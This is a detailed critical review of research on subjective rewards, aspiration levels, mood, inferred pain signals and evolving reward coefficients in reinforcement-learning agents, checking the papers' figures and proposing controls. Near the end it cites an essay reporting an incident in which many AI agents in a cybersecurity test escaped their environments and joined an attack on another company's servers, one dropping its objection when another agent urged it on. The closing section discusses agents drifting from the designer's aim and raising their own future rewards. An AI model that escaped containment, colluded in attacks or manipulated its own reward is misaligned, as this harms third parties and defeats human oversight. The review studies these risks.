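In the simplified world, Dubey and colleagues also tried starting the comparison agent at its best fixed aspiration level and lowering that level by 10% halfway through its life. The reported score rose from 132 to 145. The general idea is reasonable, since an agent needs less encouragement to explore once it has found the food. But lowering the level from 0.001 to 0.0009 only changes the worst possible value from −0.1 to −0.09, and it is hard to see how that could bring in 10% more food. The printed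 mean and standard deviation, 145.15 and 11.13, also match those of the agent with both terms exactly, although they write that the agent with the lowered aspiration did better. At least one of these results is probably a misprint, so I would not rely much on the gain unless someone reruns the public code and confirms it.

### Ten arms, four tasks

In a bandit task there is nowhere to return to, so the effect of aspirations on exploration is easier to isolate. Each of the ten arms pays a random reward around its own average, and each table entry estimates that average minus the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues ran 2,000 lives of 5,000 steps for every agent in four tasks:

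- **Distinct arms:** the best arm pays 1 on average, and the other nine pay between −1 and 0.9.
- **Near-identical arms:** the best arm pays 1, and the others pay between 0.87 and 0.97.
- **Abrupt change:** the arms are distinct, but they swap payouts at random halfway through life.
- **Constant drift:** the averages start around 0, and each moves up or down by a random amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

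The table gives the mean objective reward, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Task | Objective only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct arms | 4,384 (220) | 4,649 (183) | 4,796 (326) |
| Near-identical arms | 4,792 (135) | 4,786 (133) | 4,791 (133) |
| Abrupt change | 4,191 (180) | 4,561 (235) | 4,559 (240) |
| Constant drift | 32,220 (9,930) | 30,880 (9,933) | 34,609 (10,718) |

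With distinct arms, the best changing aspiration rose from 2 to 3.5 in four stages over the first 200 steps. It beat the fixed level, but a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) did better still, with 4,876 (171). At each step t, UCB picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 log t / N)

where N is the number of times it has picked that arm. At step 1,000, an arm with an average of 0.3 after 10 picks scores 0.3 + 1.18 = 1.48. An arm with an average of 1 after 900 picks scores 1.12, so UCB picks the less familiar arm. It gives up on that arm once the average has stayed low for long enough. An ε-greedy agent, by contrast, keeps trying arms it already knows to be bad. UCB did worse than the comparison agents after the abrupt change, because its averages still included everything it had earned before the swap.

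When the arms were nearly identical, aspirations made no difference to how much the agent earned. Picking at random would earn about 4,640 and always picking the best arm would earn 5,000, so there was little to gain. The agent with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 still received a subjective reward of about −2.5 per step. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing any better.

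### What random choices cost

In the test with an abrupt change, the agent with a fixed aspiration beat the objective-only agent by 370 points. This gap may not reflect adaptation alone, because the objective-only agent picked an arm at random on 10% of its steps and the fixed-aspiration agent never did.

A random pick in this task earns 0.055 on average, because the best arm gives 1 and the other nine average −0.05. Suppose an agent picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise always chooses the best arm, even immediately after the swap. It earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.9055 per step, or about 4,530 in a lifetime. The comparison agent earned more than that, 4,561, so no agent with this much random exploration could have matched it, whatever its reward.

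Excluding its random picks, the objective-only agent earned about 0.925 per step, slightly more than the comparison agent's 0.912. But it needed those random picks to discover that another arm had become the best. The experiment compares two ways of exploring, and the comparison agent's way lost less reward.

An aspiration of 3.5 keeps exploration brief because the agent drops an arm as soon as that arm's estimate falls below the best arm's. Its estimates for the bad arms therefore stay much too high, so when a swap suddenly lowers the best arm's reward, the agent soon has reason to try all of them again. The objective-only agent estimates the bad arms more accurately, and after the swap these low estimates keep it from favoring the new best arm until several random picks of that arm correct its estimate.

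As in the gridworld, an objective-only agent could have the same advantage. There are no future states here, so the equivalent starting value is the aspiration level itself. An objective-only agent with entries that start at 3.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and no random picks would match the comparison agent on average. Less random exploration might also help. Dubey and colleagues tuned ε but report only values of 0 or 0.1 for the bandits. With ε = 0.01, the ceiling would rise to about 4,950.

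### Why a rising aspiration keeps the agent exploring

The effect of a starting value fades, which is a problem if the arms keep changing. In the drift task, the best agent began with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. Adding the current aspiration level to each of this agent's value estimates shows that it makes the same choices as an objective-only agent that also adds 0.005 to its estimate for every arm at every step.

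The extra amounts build up only on the arms that the agent isn't picking, because actual rewards correct its estimate of the arm it keeps picking. An unpicked arm has gained 1 point after 200 steps and 2 after 400, so the agent eventually tries it again. With a constant aspiration, nothing is added, so the agent has no reason to return to an arm it has rejected unless its current choice gets worse. The rising aspiration works much like the reward for actions not taken recently that helped Singh and colleagues' agent find its worm.

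Exploration depends only on how fast the aspiration level rises. By step 5,000 the level is 26.5, while the best of the ten arms gives an average reward of about 11. The subjective reward is therefore very negative, but this doesn't affect which arm the agent picks. A designer could get the same behaviour by leaving the aspiration level at zero and adding 0.005 to every entry at each step.

Given the size of the drift, an agent that always knew the best arm would collect about 37,300. If it picked at random 10% of the time, it would collect about 33,500, because the average reward from a random arm is zero. The agent with the rising aspiration also beat that ceiling, scoring 34,609, again with no random picks. This advantage is harder to attribute to a poor choice of ε, because in a world that keeps drifting, an agent with fewer random picks would also be slower to notice changes. A recency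 bonus is a better way to explore such a world than picking at random, whether or not it is called an aspiration.

The fixed-aspiration agent's low score is more likely due to its learning rate of 0.1 than to its fixed aspiration, although Dubey and colleagues conclude that a fixed level is harmful under constant change. The lowest level in their search was 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.8, like the objective-only agent's, a starting value of 0.5 would almost disappear after one or two picks of each arm. An agent with those settings should have scored about 32,220, the same as the objective-only agent, whereas the fixed-aspiration agent they report scored 30,880.

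### Subjective reward and success

Across these experiments, the agents with the most subjective reward rarely performed best. The comparison agent that collected 772 points in the 7-by-7 world had a weight of 0.5, so its total subjective reward was 0.5 × (772 − 0.05 × 12,500), or about 73. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a positive reward for every empty cell, so it would accumulate a subjective reward of 625 but probably never find the food. Agents with very high aspirations collected little food and had very negative subjective totals. When the food moved, the objective score was similarly best at an intermediate weight on the expectation term.

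Dubey and colleagues see a trade-off here between performance and happiness, and suggest that the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy. The equivalence with starting values makes this less convincing, because the objective-only agent with the matching starting value would do just as well on average but have a subjective total of 772. The low total comes from building optimism into the reward, and a designer can avoid it by putting the optimism in the table's starting values instead.

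The researchers are cautious about comparing their agents with people. They call their definition of happiness very simple and acknowledge that it blurs the difference between wanting something and liking it. Their agents cannot adjust their own aspirations or compare themselves with others, and the researchers warn against generalising from gridworlds and bandits to real life. They still suggest that the results may help us understand depression and overconsumption, but supporting that would require evidence from people.

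Evidence from people supports a role for expectations more than for aspirations. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the effects of reward and learning on reported happiness by using a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. They found that happiness depended on learning, not reward. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* models happiness in a gambling task as a weighted sum of recent events, and finds that prediction errors carry more weight than the expected value of the gambles. In the simulations, by contrast, the comparison term accounted for most of the effect.

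### Mood as a running average of surprises

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood combines prediction errors from many actions, and so tracks whether rewards in general are getting better or worse. In their example, an animal feeds from many fruit trees. If the weather improves, all the trees bear more fruit, and learning about each tree separately wastes time. After several pleasant surprises, the animal's mood improves and it overvalues the next fruit, so its expectations for the remaining trees rise faster.

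*Navigating Uncertainty* sets out an earlier version of this model by Eldar and Niv. After each reward, mood m moves a fraction η of the way towards the latest prediction error:

m ← m + η [ r − Q − m ]

Another function keeps m between −1 and 1. The agent then learns from a perceived reward of r × bᵐ, where b is a constant. If b is greater than 1, a good mood makes rewards seem larger and a bad mood makes them seem smaller.

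Suppose b = 2, the animal expects 1 unit of fruit from a tree, and every tree now gives 1.5. If earlier surprises have raised m to 0.3, the perceived reward is 1.5 × 2^0.3 ≈ 1.85. The prediction error is then 0.85, compared with 0.5 at m = 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the expectation rises by 0.085 instead of 0.05. For this tree, that is equivalent to raising the learning rate to 0.17.

The formula would not help the corridor agent when its food disappears, because a reward of 0 remains 0 in any mood. It could also do harm by making mood and expectations keep swinging in a world that isn't changing. Eldar and colleagues point out that a good mood makes outcomes seem better, which produces more positive surprises and an even better mood. Expectations then rise too high, the next outcomes disappoint, and the cycle can reverse.

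Their paper is a theoretical proposal and doesn't test an artificial agent. *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making* (Chelu and Precup, 2025) does add a mood-like mechanism to actor-critic agents, as momentum in the policy updates. The agents needed fewer updates to reach the best policy, especially in tasks with long horizons. But the momentum acts on the policy rather than the reward, and the abstract reports no test in which the environment changed.

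Older agents came closer to such a test. Moerland and colleagues describe several that derived a mood-like signal from the ratio of short-term to long-term average reward, which falls when rewards decline. They also report that some agents with simulated emotions adapted better to a changing environment, though these agents differ widely in what their emotions measure and control. A good test of Eldar and Niv's model would use a set of food sites whose yields rise and fall together. The control would be an agent that has no mood but whose learning rate grows with its prediction errors, so that it too would learn faster after a run of surprises. Because the control would still treat each site separately, any remaining advantage for the mood agent would have to come from carrying information from one site to the next.

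## Adding an inferred pain signal to well-being

In Eldar and Niv's model, a bad mood makes the next reward seem smaller. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, subtract an aversive signal from the reward instead. They start with the well-being reward of Dubey and colleagues, written here as f_h, and turn it into

f_w = f_h − w₄ b

The "pain belief" b is the estimated probability that the agent is in a hidden state labelled "pain". The weight w₄ lies between 0 and 1. The program infers b from whether f_h has been negative. Petrowski and Gašić call this introspection because the agent estimates its own state instead of that of its surroundings. They hope to extend it to agents that infer the states of others.

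### From happiness to pain belief

The program uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves with fixed probabilities between states that can't be observed directly. Each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Here the hidden states are pain and no pain. The observation is "noxious" if f_h is below zero and "harmless" otherwise.

Petrowski and Gašić adapted two sets of probabilities from Eckert, Pabst and Endres (2022), in *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, who modelled how people might infer pain from bodily sensations:

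| Probability | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at the start | 0.223 | 0.777 |
| Pain now, if there was pain one step ago | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain now, if there was no pain one step ago | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Noxious observation during pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Noxious observation without pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each update has two stages. Suppose the normal model's belief is 0.223. Before looking at the new observation, the program predicts the chance of pain on this step:

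0.3 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 0.777 = 0.222

It then applies Bayes' rule. If the observation is noxious, the new belief is

(0.8 × 0.222) / (0.8 × 0.222 + 0.1 × 0.778) = 0.70

If the observation is harmless, the probabilities 0.2 and 0.9 take the place of 0.8 and 0.1, and the belief falls to 0.06.

With these probabilities, the normal model smooths f_h very little, although Petrowski and Gašić describe it as a low-pass filter that turns f_h into a stable belief. Pain is almost as likely after a step without pain (0.2) as after a step with it (0.3), so the previous belief has little effect on the next one. The belief always lies between 0.05 and 0.08 after a harmless observation, and between 0.67 and 0.75 after a noxious one. The normal model therefore does little more than add a roughly constant penalty whenever f_h is negative.

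In the chronic model, observations don't change the belief about the hidden state. A noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 in both states, so neither it nor a harmless observation is evidence for either state. The belief depends only on the transition probabilities. It starts at 0.777 and settles at 7/9, or about 0.778.

Eckert and colleagues chose such probabilities to represent a patient whose expectation of pain overrides harmless sensations. But their model also adjusts its probabilities after each series of observations. In one simulation of exposure therapy, harmless sensations made the patient's belief dip slightly before returning to its high level. Petrowski and Gašić keep the probabilities fixed, so their chronic agent's belief can't dip even that much.

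### What happened when the food moved

Petrowski and Gašić based their two worlds, one with fixed food and one with moving food, on the 7-by-7 grids of Dubey and colleagues. As in those grids, the food moves every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life, and γ is 0.99. There are no poison cells or sinkholes, which helps explain why the scores are higher.

For each world, Petrowski and Gašić tried 312,130 combinations of settings, with 300 runs of each. They call these reward functions, but the number counts every pairing of five learning rates and two exploration rates separately, so there were about 31,000 different settings of the reward itself. This table gives the mean objective reward of the best agent of each kind when the food moved:

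| Terms in f_h | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectation | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| Comparison | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Objective and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Objective and comparison | 4,009 | 4,166 | 4,205 |
| Expectation and comparison | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The pain signal nearly doubled or more than doubled the food collected by the objective-only agent, depending on the pain model. But an agent with only the comparison term and no pain signal collected 4,171, more than the objective-only agent did with either pain model. Adding pain to agents that already had the comparison term raised their totals by 2 to 197 points.

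The chronic model did better than the normal one in all seven rows. If the benefit came from inferring an internal state, one would expect the normal model to do better, since it uses its observations.

### Constant pain is an aspiration level

Petrowski and Gašić themselves describe the chronic model as "approximating a constant decrement similar to the fixed aspiration level" of Dubey and colleagues. The similarity is closer than this suggests. The best objective-only agent with chronic pain had w₁ = 0.7 and w₄ = 0.9, so its reward was

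0.7r − 0.9 × 0.778 = 0.7(r − 1)

The best comparison-only agent without pain had w₃ = 0.1 and an aspiration level of 1, so its reward was 0.1(r − 1). Both agents had a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01, and their rewards differ only by a constant factor, so they are in effect the same agent. Their scores, 4,143 and 4,171, differ by about two standard errors. Some difference can arise because the belief starts slightly below its final value, which is enough to break ties between actions differently.

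The normal model also produces a constant pain signal in the objective-only case. Without poison, the objective reward is never negative, so every observation is harmless and the belief settles at 0.054. The agent that earned 3,102 points had a pain weight of 1, so the signal subtracted 0.054 from its reward at each step.

These agents can be compared by their "effective aspiration level", ρ′. Any reward that takes one value at the food and another everywhere else has the form A(r − ρ′), where A is the difference between the two values. This is the reward of a comparison agent with an aspiration level of ρ′. For the objective-only agent with normal pain, w₁ is 0.1, so ρ′ is 0.054/0.1 = 0.54.

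The comparison term makes the normal model's belief vary, but this hardly changes the calculation, because the belief gives the agent almost no information beyond whether it has just received food. The belief is about 0.05 at the food and about 0.75 in an empty cell, where f_h is negative, with a slight lag on the first step after a change. The best comparison-only agent with normal pain had w₃ = 0.9, w₄ = 1 and an aspiration level of 0.9. Its reward was therefore about 0.04 at the food and −1.56 elsewhere, which gives an effective aspiration level of 1.56/1.60 = 0.98.

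The best agents without an expectation term line up as follows:

| Terms in f_h | Pain model | Effective aspiration level | Mean objective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | None | 0 | 1,587 |
| Objective | Normal | 0.54 | 3,102 |
| Objective and comparison | None | 0.91 | 4,009 |
| Objective and comparison | Normal | 0.97 | 4,166 |
| Comparison | Normal | 0.98 | 4,173 |
| Comparison | Chronic | 0.99 | 4,178 |
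| Comparison | None | 1.00 | 4,171 |
| Objective | Chronic | 1.00 | 4,143 |
| Objective and comparison | Chronic | 1.00 | 4,205 |

The score rises with the effective aspiration level until that level is close to 1, and which terms produce the level doesn't matter much. The differences in score near the top are small, and these agents also have different learning rates.

A level of 1 suits this world because it makes the reward at the food zero. The table of values also starts at zero, so however long the agent stays at the food, the entry for staying never rises above the entries for untried actions. Once the food has gone, a single unrewarded step lowers that entry below those for untried actions. In Sun and colleagues' terms, 1 is the smallest level that guarantees the starting values are an upper bound on the true ones.

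At a level of 0.54, a fully trained agent has to unlearn staying at the old site. With a learning rate of 0.9, it needs 68 unrewarded steps there before the entry for staying drops below that of an untried action. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs several hundred. This may explain why, in the objective-only case, the normal-pain agent did best with a learning rate of 0.9 and the chronic-pain agent with 0.1. Petrowski and Gašić take this result as a sign that the two perception models learn differently, but the different sizes of the deduction are enough to produce such a contrast.

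The normal-pain agent could not have reached a higher level with different weights, because it already had the largest pain weight in the search and the smallest non-zero weight on the objective reward. A designer who wanted a larger deduction could have subtracted a larger number directly.

### Why chronic pain still added 41 points

With all three terms, chronic pain raised the score from 4,195 to 4,236. A higher aspiration level might provide the same gain, because the search capped aspiration levels and weights at 1, which restricted the agents without pain. When f_h contains several terms, each adds to the reward for food, but only the comparison term subtracts a constant. With ρ capped at 1, that constant can't be as large as the combined reward for food.

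The best chronic-pain agent with all three terms had w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.7, w₃ = 0.7, w₄ = 1 and an aspiration level of 1. Its reward was

1.5r − 0.7Q(s, a) − 0.7 − 0.778

An agent without pain would receive exactly this reward if its aspiration level were 2.11, because 0.7 × 2.11 = 1.478. The best chronic-pain agent with the expectation and comparison terms is likewise equivalent to a pain-free agent with an aspiration level of about 2. The grid did not extend far enough to include either of these pain-free agents. The same limit explains the gain of 197 points for the objective and comparison terms together, because without pain their effective aspiration level could be no higher than 1/1.1 = 0.91.

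The gain of 41 points is also only about 1% of the score, or 2.6 standard errors treating the two sets of runs as independent. With the pain weight included, the search had six times as many combinations to try for each pain model, and Petrowski and Gašić appear to have selected the best combinations and scored them on the same runs. This could have inflated the gain a little.

### When the belief does respond

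The pain belief is more informative when f_h contains the expectation term but no comparison term. The observation is then noxious when the agent receives less than its table entry for that action. An empty cell is therefore noxious only if the agent expected something there, for example because the cell used to contain food.

The best expectation-only agent with normal pain shows how this can help. It had w₂ = 0.1, w₄ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. While the food stays in place, the entry for staying there settles at 0.46 and the belief at 0.05. On the first step after the food is gone, f_h is 0.1 × (0 − 0.46), which is slightly negative, so the belief jumps to 0.67 and the deduction rises from 0.05 to 0.61. The entry for staying drops below zero after seven such steps, compared with 65 if the belief had remained at 0.05.

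So a varying pain signal can speed up unlearning at the right moment. This jump probably explains part of the rise from 2,371 points to 3,896. The rest probably comes from the small deduction that remains even when every observation is harmless, and from less random exploration, since the agent with pain explored at random on 1% of its steps and the agent without pain on 10%.

The chronic agent nevertheless scored 4,198 with the same expectation term and a constant deduction. Its entry for staying settles at only 0.22 and drops below zero after three unrewarded steps, so it doesn't need a signal that rises when the food disappears. The constant deduction also helps during the search for the new site, because the chronic agent keeps losing the same amount at every empty cell. The normal agent's deduction almost disappears as soon as its entries become negative, because an empty cell is then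 no worse than it expects and the observations become harmless.

Normal pain added little when the agent also had the comparison term. The best such agents in the non-stationary world had an aspiration level of 1 with full weight, so most empty cells were noxious whatever the agent expected. Normal pain added 28 points for agents with expectations and comparisons, and a statistically non-significant 15 points for agents with all three terms.

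The best result for a varying belief comes from the world where the food never moved. With expectations and comparisons, the normal-pain agent earned 2,311 points in 2,500 steps, compared with 2,300 for chronic pain and 2,291 for no pain. Its aspiration level was only 0.01, so an empty cell was noxious only until the entry for the action leading there dropped below −0.01. Such an action therefore brought a sharp penalty on the first try and a much smaller one after that. The lead over chronic pain is about two standard errors, but it isn't evidence of better adaptation because nothing changed in that world.

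A control could separate these effects by replacing the normal agent's belief with a constant, such as its lifetime average. If the agent then did worse, the variation in the belief would be useful. Agents without pain should also have aspiration levels above 1, so that they can reach the same total deduction.

### Does the agent know anything about itself?

Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent performs better when it models one of its own aversive states, and that this "self-awareness enhances adaptation". The results show that adding a pain term can greatly improve an agent with no aspiration level, but they don't show that the improvement depends on a self-model, since the most successful version ignores everything that happens to the agent.

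The normal model uses its observations, but they add little information, because the program has already calculated f_h and the belief is a function of the signs of f_h so far. The gridworld also contains no injury, so the belief can't be right or wrong.

Models of animal pain usually include such a hidden fact. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) reviews models in which an agent infers the state of its body from uncertain signals and uses this belief to choose protective actions. The belief can be wrong, and this affects what the agent does. The review includes the hypothesis that an animal protecting an injured limb gets less evidence that the limb has healed, so it may go on believing the limb is injured.

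A designer could give an artificial agent a similar problem by adding a hidden fault that makes some movements harmful for a while, and a sensor that sometimes gives false alarms. An agent with a good model of the fault could rest when necessary and start moving again once the fault had cleared. A constant deduction wouldn't indicate whether the fault was still present, so this would be a better test of whether inferring an aversive state helps.

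One result in the existing experiment might favour the normal model. With the objective and expectation terms together, the chronic model produced the best agent but also the worst ones. This fits with a constant deduction, which can easily be too large. If w₁ and w₂ are both 0.1 and w₄ is 1, even the first visit to the food gives a subjective reward of 0.2 − 0.78 = −0.58. The normal model reduces its deduction when the agent is doing well, so it may be less sensitive to badly chosen weights. The scores of the best agents can't show this robustness.

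### High scores with negative well-being

Petrowski and Gašić compare the total well-being reward of two agents with the objective and expectation terms. The normal-pain agent collected 3,814 points of objective reward, and its total well-being was mostly positive. Its well-being dipped when the food moved, then recovered before the agent had found the new site. The chronic-pain agent collected more objective reward, 4,215 points, but its total well-being was negative throughout its life. Its momentary well-being rose to about zero at the food and fell below zero whenever the food was gone.

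They call this relief-seeking and compare it to the temporary relief that painkillers or addictive drugs bring. The pattern follows from the best weights. With w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.3 and w₄ = 0.5, food brings a reward of 0.4 before the deductions, and chronic pain removes 0.39 of it. Once the agent is used to the food, the expectation term removes nearly all of the rest. The reward at the food is therefore close to zero, and the total can only fall while the agent searches.

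As with high aspirations, an agent can perform this well without a negative total. The objective-only agent with chronic pain receives 0 at the food and −0.7 on each of its 857 steps elsewhere, for a total of about −600. The matching agent without pain, whose table entries start at 100, would have a total of about 4,143.

Petrowski and Gašić also write that high performance despite negative well-being agrees with findings on chronic pain and quality of life. The comparison with patients is weak, because the constant deduction helps the agent by making it search, and the simulation includes none of the ways pain can interfere with a task. Eckert and colleagues cite evidence that chronic pain in people is associated with lower productivity and poorer social functioning.

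## Whether the agent's needs should themselves change

In the experiments so far, a designer or a search fixed the reward formula before the agent's life began. Some formulas let a need's importance change with experience, and some bandit agents had aspiration levels that rose on a schedule. But none of these agents could permanently stop valuing something its designer had rewarded. This is a problem if the environment changes so much that the old reward leads the agent to harm itself.

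Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulates a population whose rewards can change through an algorithm called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation).

### How rewards pass from mother to offspring

The agents, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world of growing plants. They eat the plants, spend energy on everything they do, and reproduce by touching another Ent that is large enough and has stored enough energy. An Ent lives for about 200 seconds at most, and dies sooner if it starves or other Ents eat it. At each step, its reward is

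R = θ_food f + θ_birth b + θ_pain p + θ₁C₁ + … + θ₄C₄

Here f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced, and p stands for injury or early death. The C terms are changes in the Ent's holdings of four "currencies", the last of which is coins. The coefficients θ weight each term. At first, the reward is 0.3 for a unit of food, 1 for a birth, 0.3 for a coin, and −1 for an early death. The coefficient for pain (p) never changes, which gives the others a fixed scale.

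Each Ent inherits its coefficients from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares its totals with this record. If it has earned more from coins than expected, its offspring inherits a slightly higher coin coefficient and a higher expectation. If it has earned less, both go down.

Suppose an Ent that values a coin at 0.30 has collected ten coins by the time it gives birth, for a total of 3.0. If the expected total at its age is 2.5 and the coefficient changes in steps of 0.01, its offspring will value a coin at 0.31. If the expected total is 3.5, the offspring will value it at 0.29.

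An individual's rewards therefore change mainly between generations. The printed algorithm also updates the mother's own coefficients at each birth, although Bailey describes only the change passed to offspring. But all the Ents share one neural network, which PPO trains throughout the run, so the network's rewards change while it is learning.

Bailey's list of the network's inputs doesn't include an Ent's own coefficients. An Ent that inherits a low value for coins therefore behaves like any other Ent in the same situation. Its rewards have a small effect on the shared network, so the population's behaviour follows the coefficients of all its members. Bailey compares this to a majority vote.

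### Too many coins

Coins bring reward but are otherwise useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. With a frozen network and a constant coin supply, up to 30 coins every 10 seconds did not affect populations, but at 50 or more they always died out. In the main test, the supply starts at 10 coins every 10 seconds and rises steadily, reaching 107 in the slow version or 150 in the fast version after 10,000 seconds. A run ends after 20,000 seconds or when no Ents are left.

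The table shows how many populations survived, with the mean time to extinction in brackets where none did. "Evolving bodies" means that offspring also inherited altered physical traits, such as size and lifespan.

| Condition | Slow increase | Fast increase |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Frozen network, evolving bodies | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
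| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Learning, fixed rewards, evolving bodies | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Learning, changing rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, changing rewards, evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

Populations that learned with fixed rewards lasted about 60% longer than those with a frozen network, but all of them died out. When rewards could change and bodies stayed the same, most populations survived. Their reward coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04, while the coefficients for food and births hardly changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer abandoned food for them.

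Bailey writes that collecting fewer coins and eating and reproducing more would also have earned more under the original reward, but the network did not learn this in time. If so, the fixed reward was usable and the learning was too slow, a limitation that a well-chosen subjective reward can compensate for. However, this explanation is uncertain because four coins earn 1.2, more than the reward for a birth or the penalty for an early death. An Ent also gets no reward for what happens to the population after it dies, so maximizing its own reward could still contribute to extinction. Training a fixed-reward network at a high coin supply, with a restart after each extinction, would help show whether the fixed reward was usable.

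When their bodies could evolve, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived under the slow increase, and the population eventually grew so large that it could collect nearly all the coins and still survive. Under the fast increase, every population died out. Bailey suggests that random changes to their bodies harmed the Ents before the rewards had time to adjust.

### Vitamins, poisons and unfamiliar objects

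In other tests, coins affected the Ents directly. "Vitamins" raised an Ent's stored energy and its chance of reproducing, while "poisons" lowered both. The coefficient again started at 0.3.

All 12 populations with vitamins survived. The vitamin coefficient reached its upper limit of 1 after about 4,000 seconds when the vitamins were strong and 8,000 when they were weak. The food coefficient fell to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, so in the weak case one vitamin gave as much reward as 25 units of food. These populations might have trouble if the vitamins disappeared, but Bailey didn't test this.

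With a weak poison and a slow increase, 9 of 12 populations survived, and the coefficient fell to 0.01. With a strong poison and a fast increase, all 12 died out after about 5,000 seconds on average. Bailey attributes the difference to the speed of the increase, but the strength of the poison changed too, so either could be responsible.

The reported results include no fixed-reward baseline for vitamins or poisons. Survival with vitamins is weak evidence for RULE, because extra energy should also help Ents with a fixed reward of 0.3. The changes in the coefficients are more informative, but they were slow, taking 4,000 to 8,000 seconds, or 20 to 40 maximum lifespans.

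To test how a population responds to new objects, Bailey trained one without any coins and started the coin coefficient at only 0.001. Coins then appeared in one run and vitamins in another. The vitamin coefficient reached 1 after about 15,000 seconds, while the coin coefficient stayed near zero for the full 20,000. Even in this test, the designer had included a term for the new object in the reward formula. Bailey leaves open how agents could add one themselves.

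### Why the rewards change in a useful direction

RULE raises the value of anything a mother has earned more from than expected, whether or not it is useful. The coefficients shift toward useful objects because Ents that collect vitamins reproduce more often than Ents that spend too long on coins, so the vitamin collectors' experience has more influence on later coefficients. The test with new objects is the best evidence for this, since the coins and vitamins had the same starting coefficient and supply schedule.

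The fall in the coin coefficient during the main test is harder to interpret, because it began while the supply was still harmless. Part of it may be a side effect of comparing rewards instead of numbers of coins. If the coefficient drops from 0.30 to 0.27, ten coins earn 2.7 instead of 3.0. Unless the expected reward falls just as fast, a mother that collects the usual ten coins will seem to have done worse than expected, and the coefficient will drop again. Comparing numbers of coins would remove this feedback.

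For agents that have no offspring, Bailey suggests replacing an agent with an updated version whenever it meets some resource condition. With a single agent, there would be no comparison between more and less successful lives. If the agent happened to collect many coins before meeting the condition, its updated version would value coins more, even if collecting them had slowed the agent down. The method would need another way to distinguish useful habits from neutral or harmful ones.

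### The case for wants that stay fixed

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), an essay in The Transmitter, the biologist Anthony Zador proposes that AI safety researchers should learn from brains, where a few wants keep control of a much larger cognitive system.

The essay opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their separate environments. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another urged it on. Zador defines a system as knowing that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and as caring if the fact changes what it does. Giving a system more knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act on it.

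Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how the brain might keep such control. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, uses a relatively static set of evolved rules to guide a learning subsystem that includes the cortex. The steering subsystem can change somewhat during life, but far less than the cortex.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) similarly proposes that all of an artificial agent's later goals arise from a small set of basic directives, which the agent would not acquire or replace. The paper cites MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture in which thinking can change goals, priorities and expected rewards but cannot directly alter needs.

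A homeostatic agent can learn a new route to food, or a new kind of food, while its need for energy stays the same. This suggests a baseline that Bailey did not include, an Ent whose reward is the fall in its energy deficit. If that Ent is hungry, a weak vitamin earns it 0.5, a weak poison −0.5 and a coin nothing, from the first time it picks one up. This reward would miss the effects on reproduction, but it would rank the three objects correctly without having to change over many generations. Bailey's experiments show that a population can correct a badly chosen reward for an object. Correcting such a reward is easier to justify than changing an underlying need.

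A fixed need can still become wrong if the body changes. In Bailey's populations with evolving bodies and an ordinary coin supply, the energy reserve Ents kept rose from 1.0 to 2.1 units. A set point written for the original bodies would have been too low for the later ones.

### The risk of drifting from the designer's aim

If the designer had wanted the coins in Bailey's world collected, the surviving populations whose bodies stayed the same would have failed, because they stopped collecting most of the coins when doing so interfered with eating and reproducing. Bailey avoids a permanent objective because it may become unsuitable in new conditions, and writes that later populations must "act against the will of the initial population". That is a benefit if the aim is to model living things, but a risk if the agents are supposed to do a particular task.

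Reading the coefficients may not reveal what has happened, because the same coefficients are compatible with different underlying goals. Bailey gives the hypothetical example of a population that comes to value eating above everything else. The advantage could come from outcompeting another species that would otherwise take up space, even though the preference might look like a need for food.

An agent that can change its reward might raise the value of whatever is easy to get. Bailey looked for this in runs with a constant coin supply and found no systematic increase in the coefficients, perhaps because the need to survive limits which behaviours can succeed. This result is only mildly reassuring, because training favours actions that bring an Ent reward during its own life, while RULE mainly changes the rewards of its offspring. Training therefore gave the network little incentive to manipulate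 the process. An agent that could raise its own future rewards would have a stronger incentive to do so.

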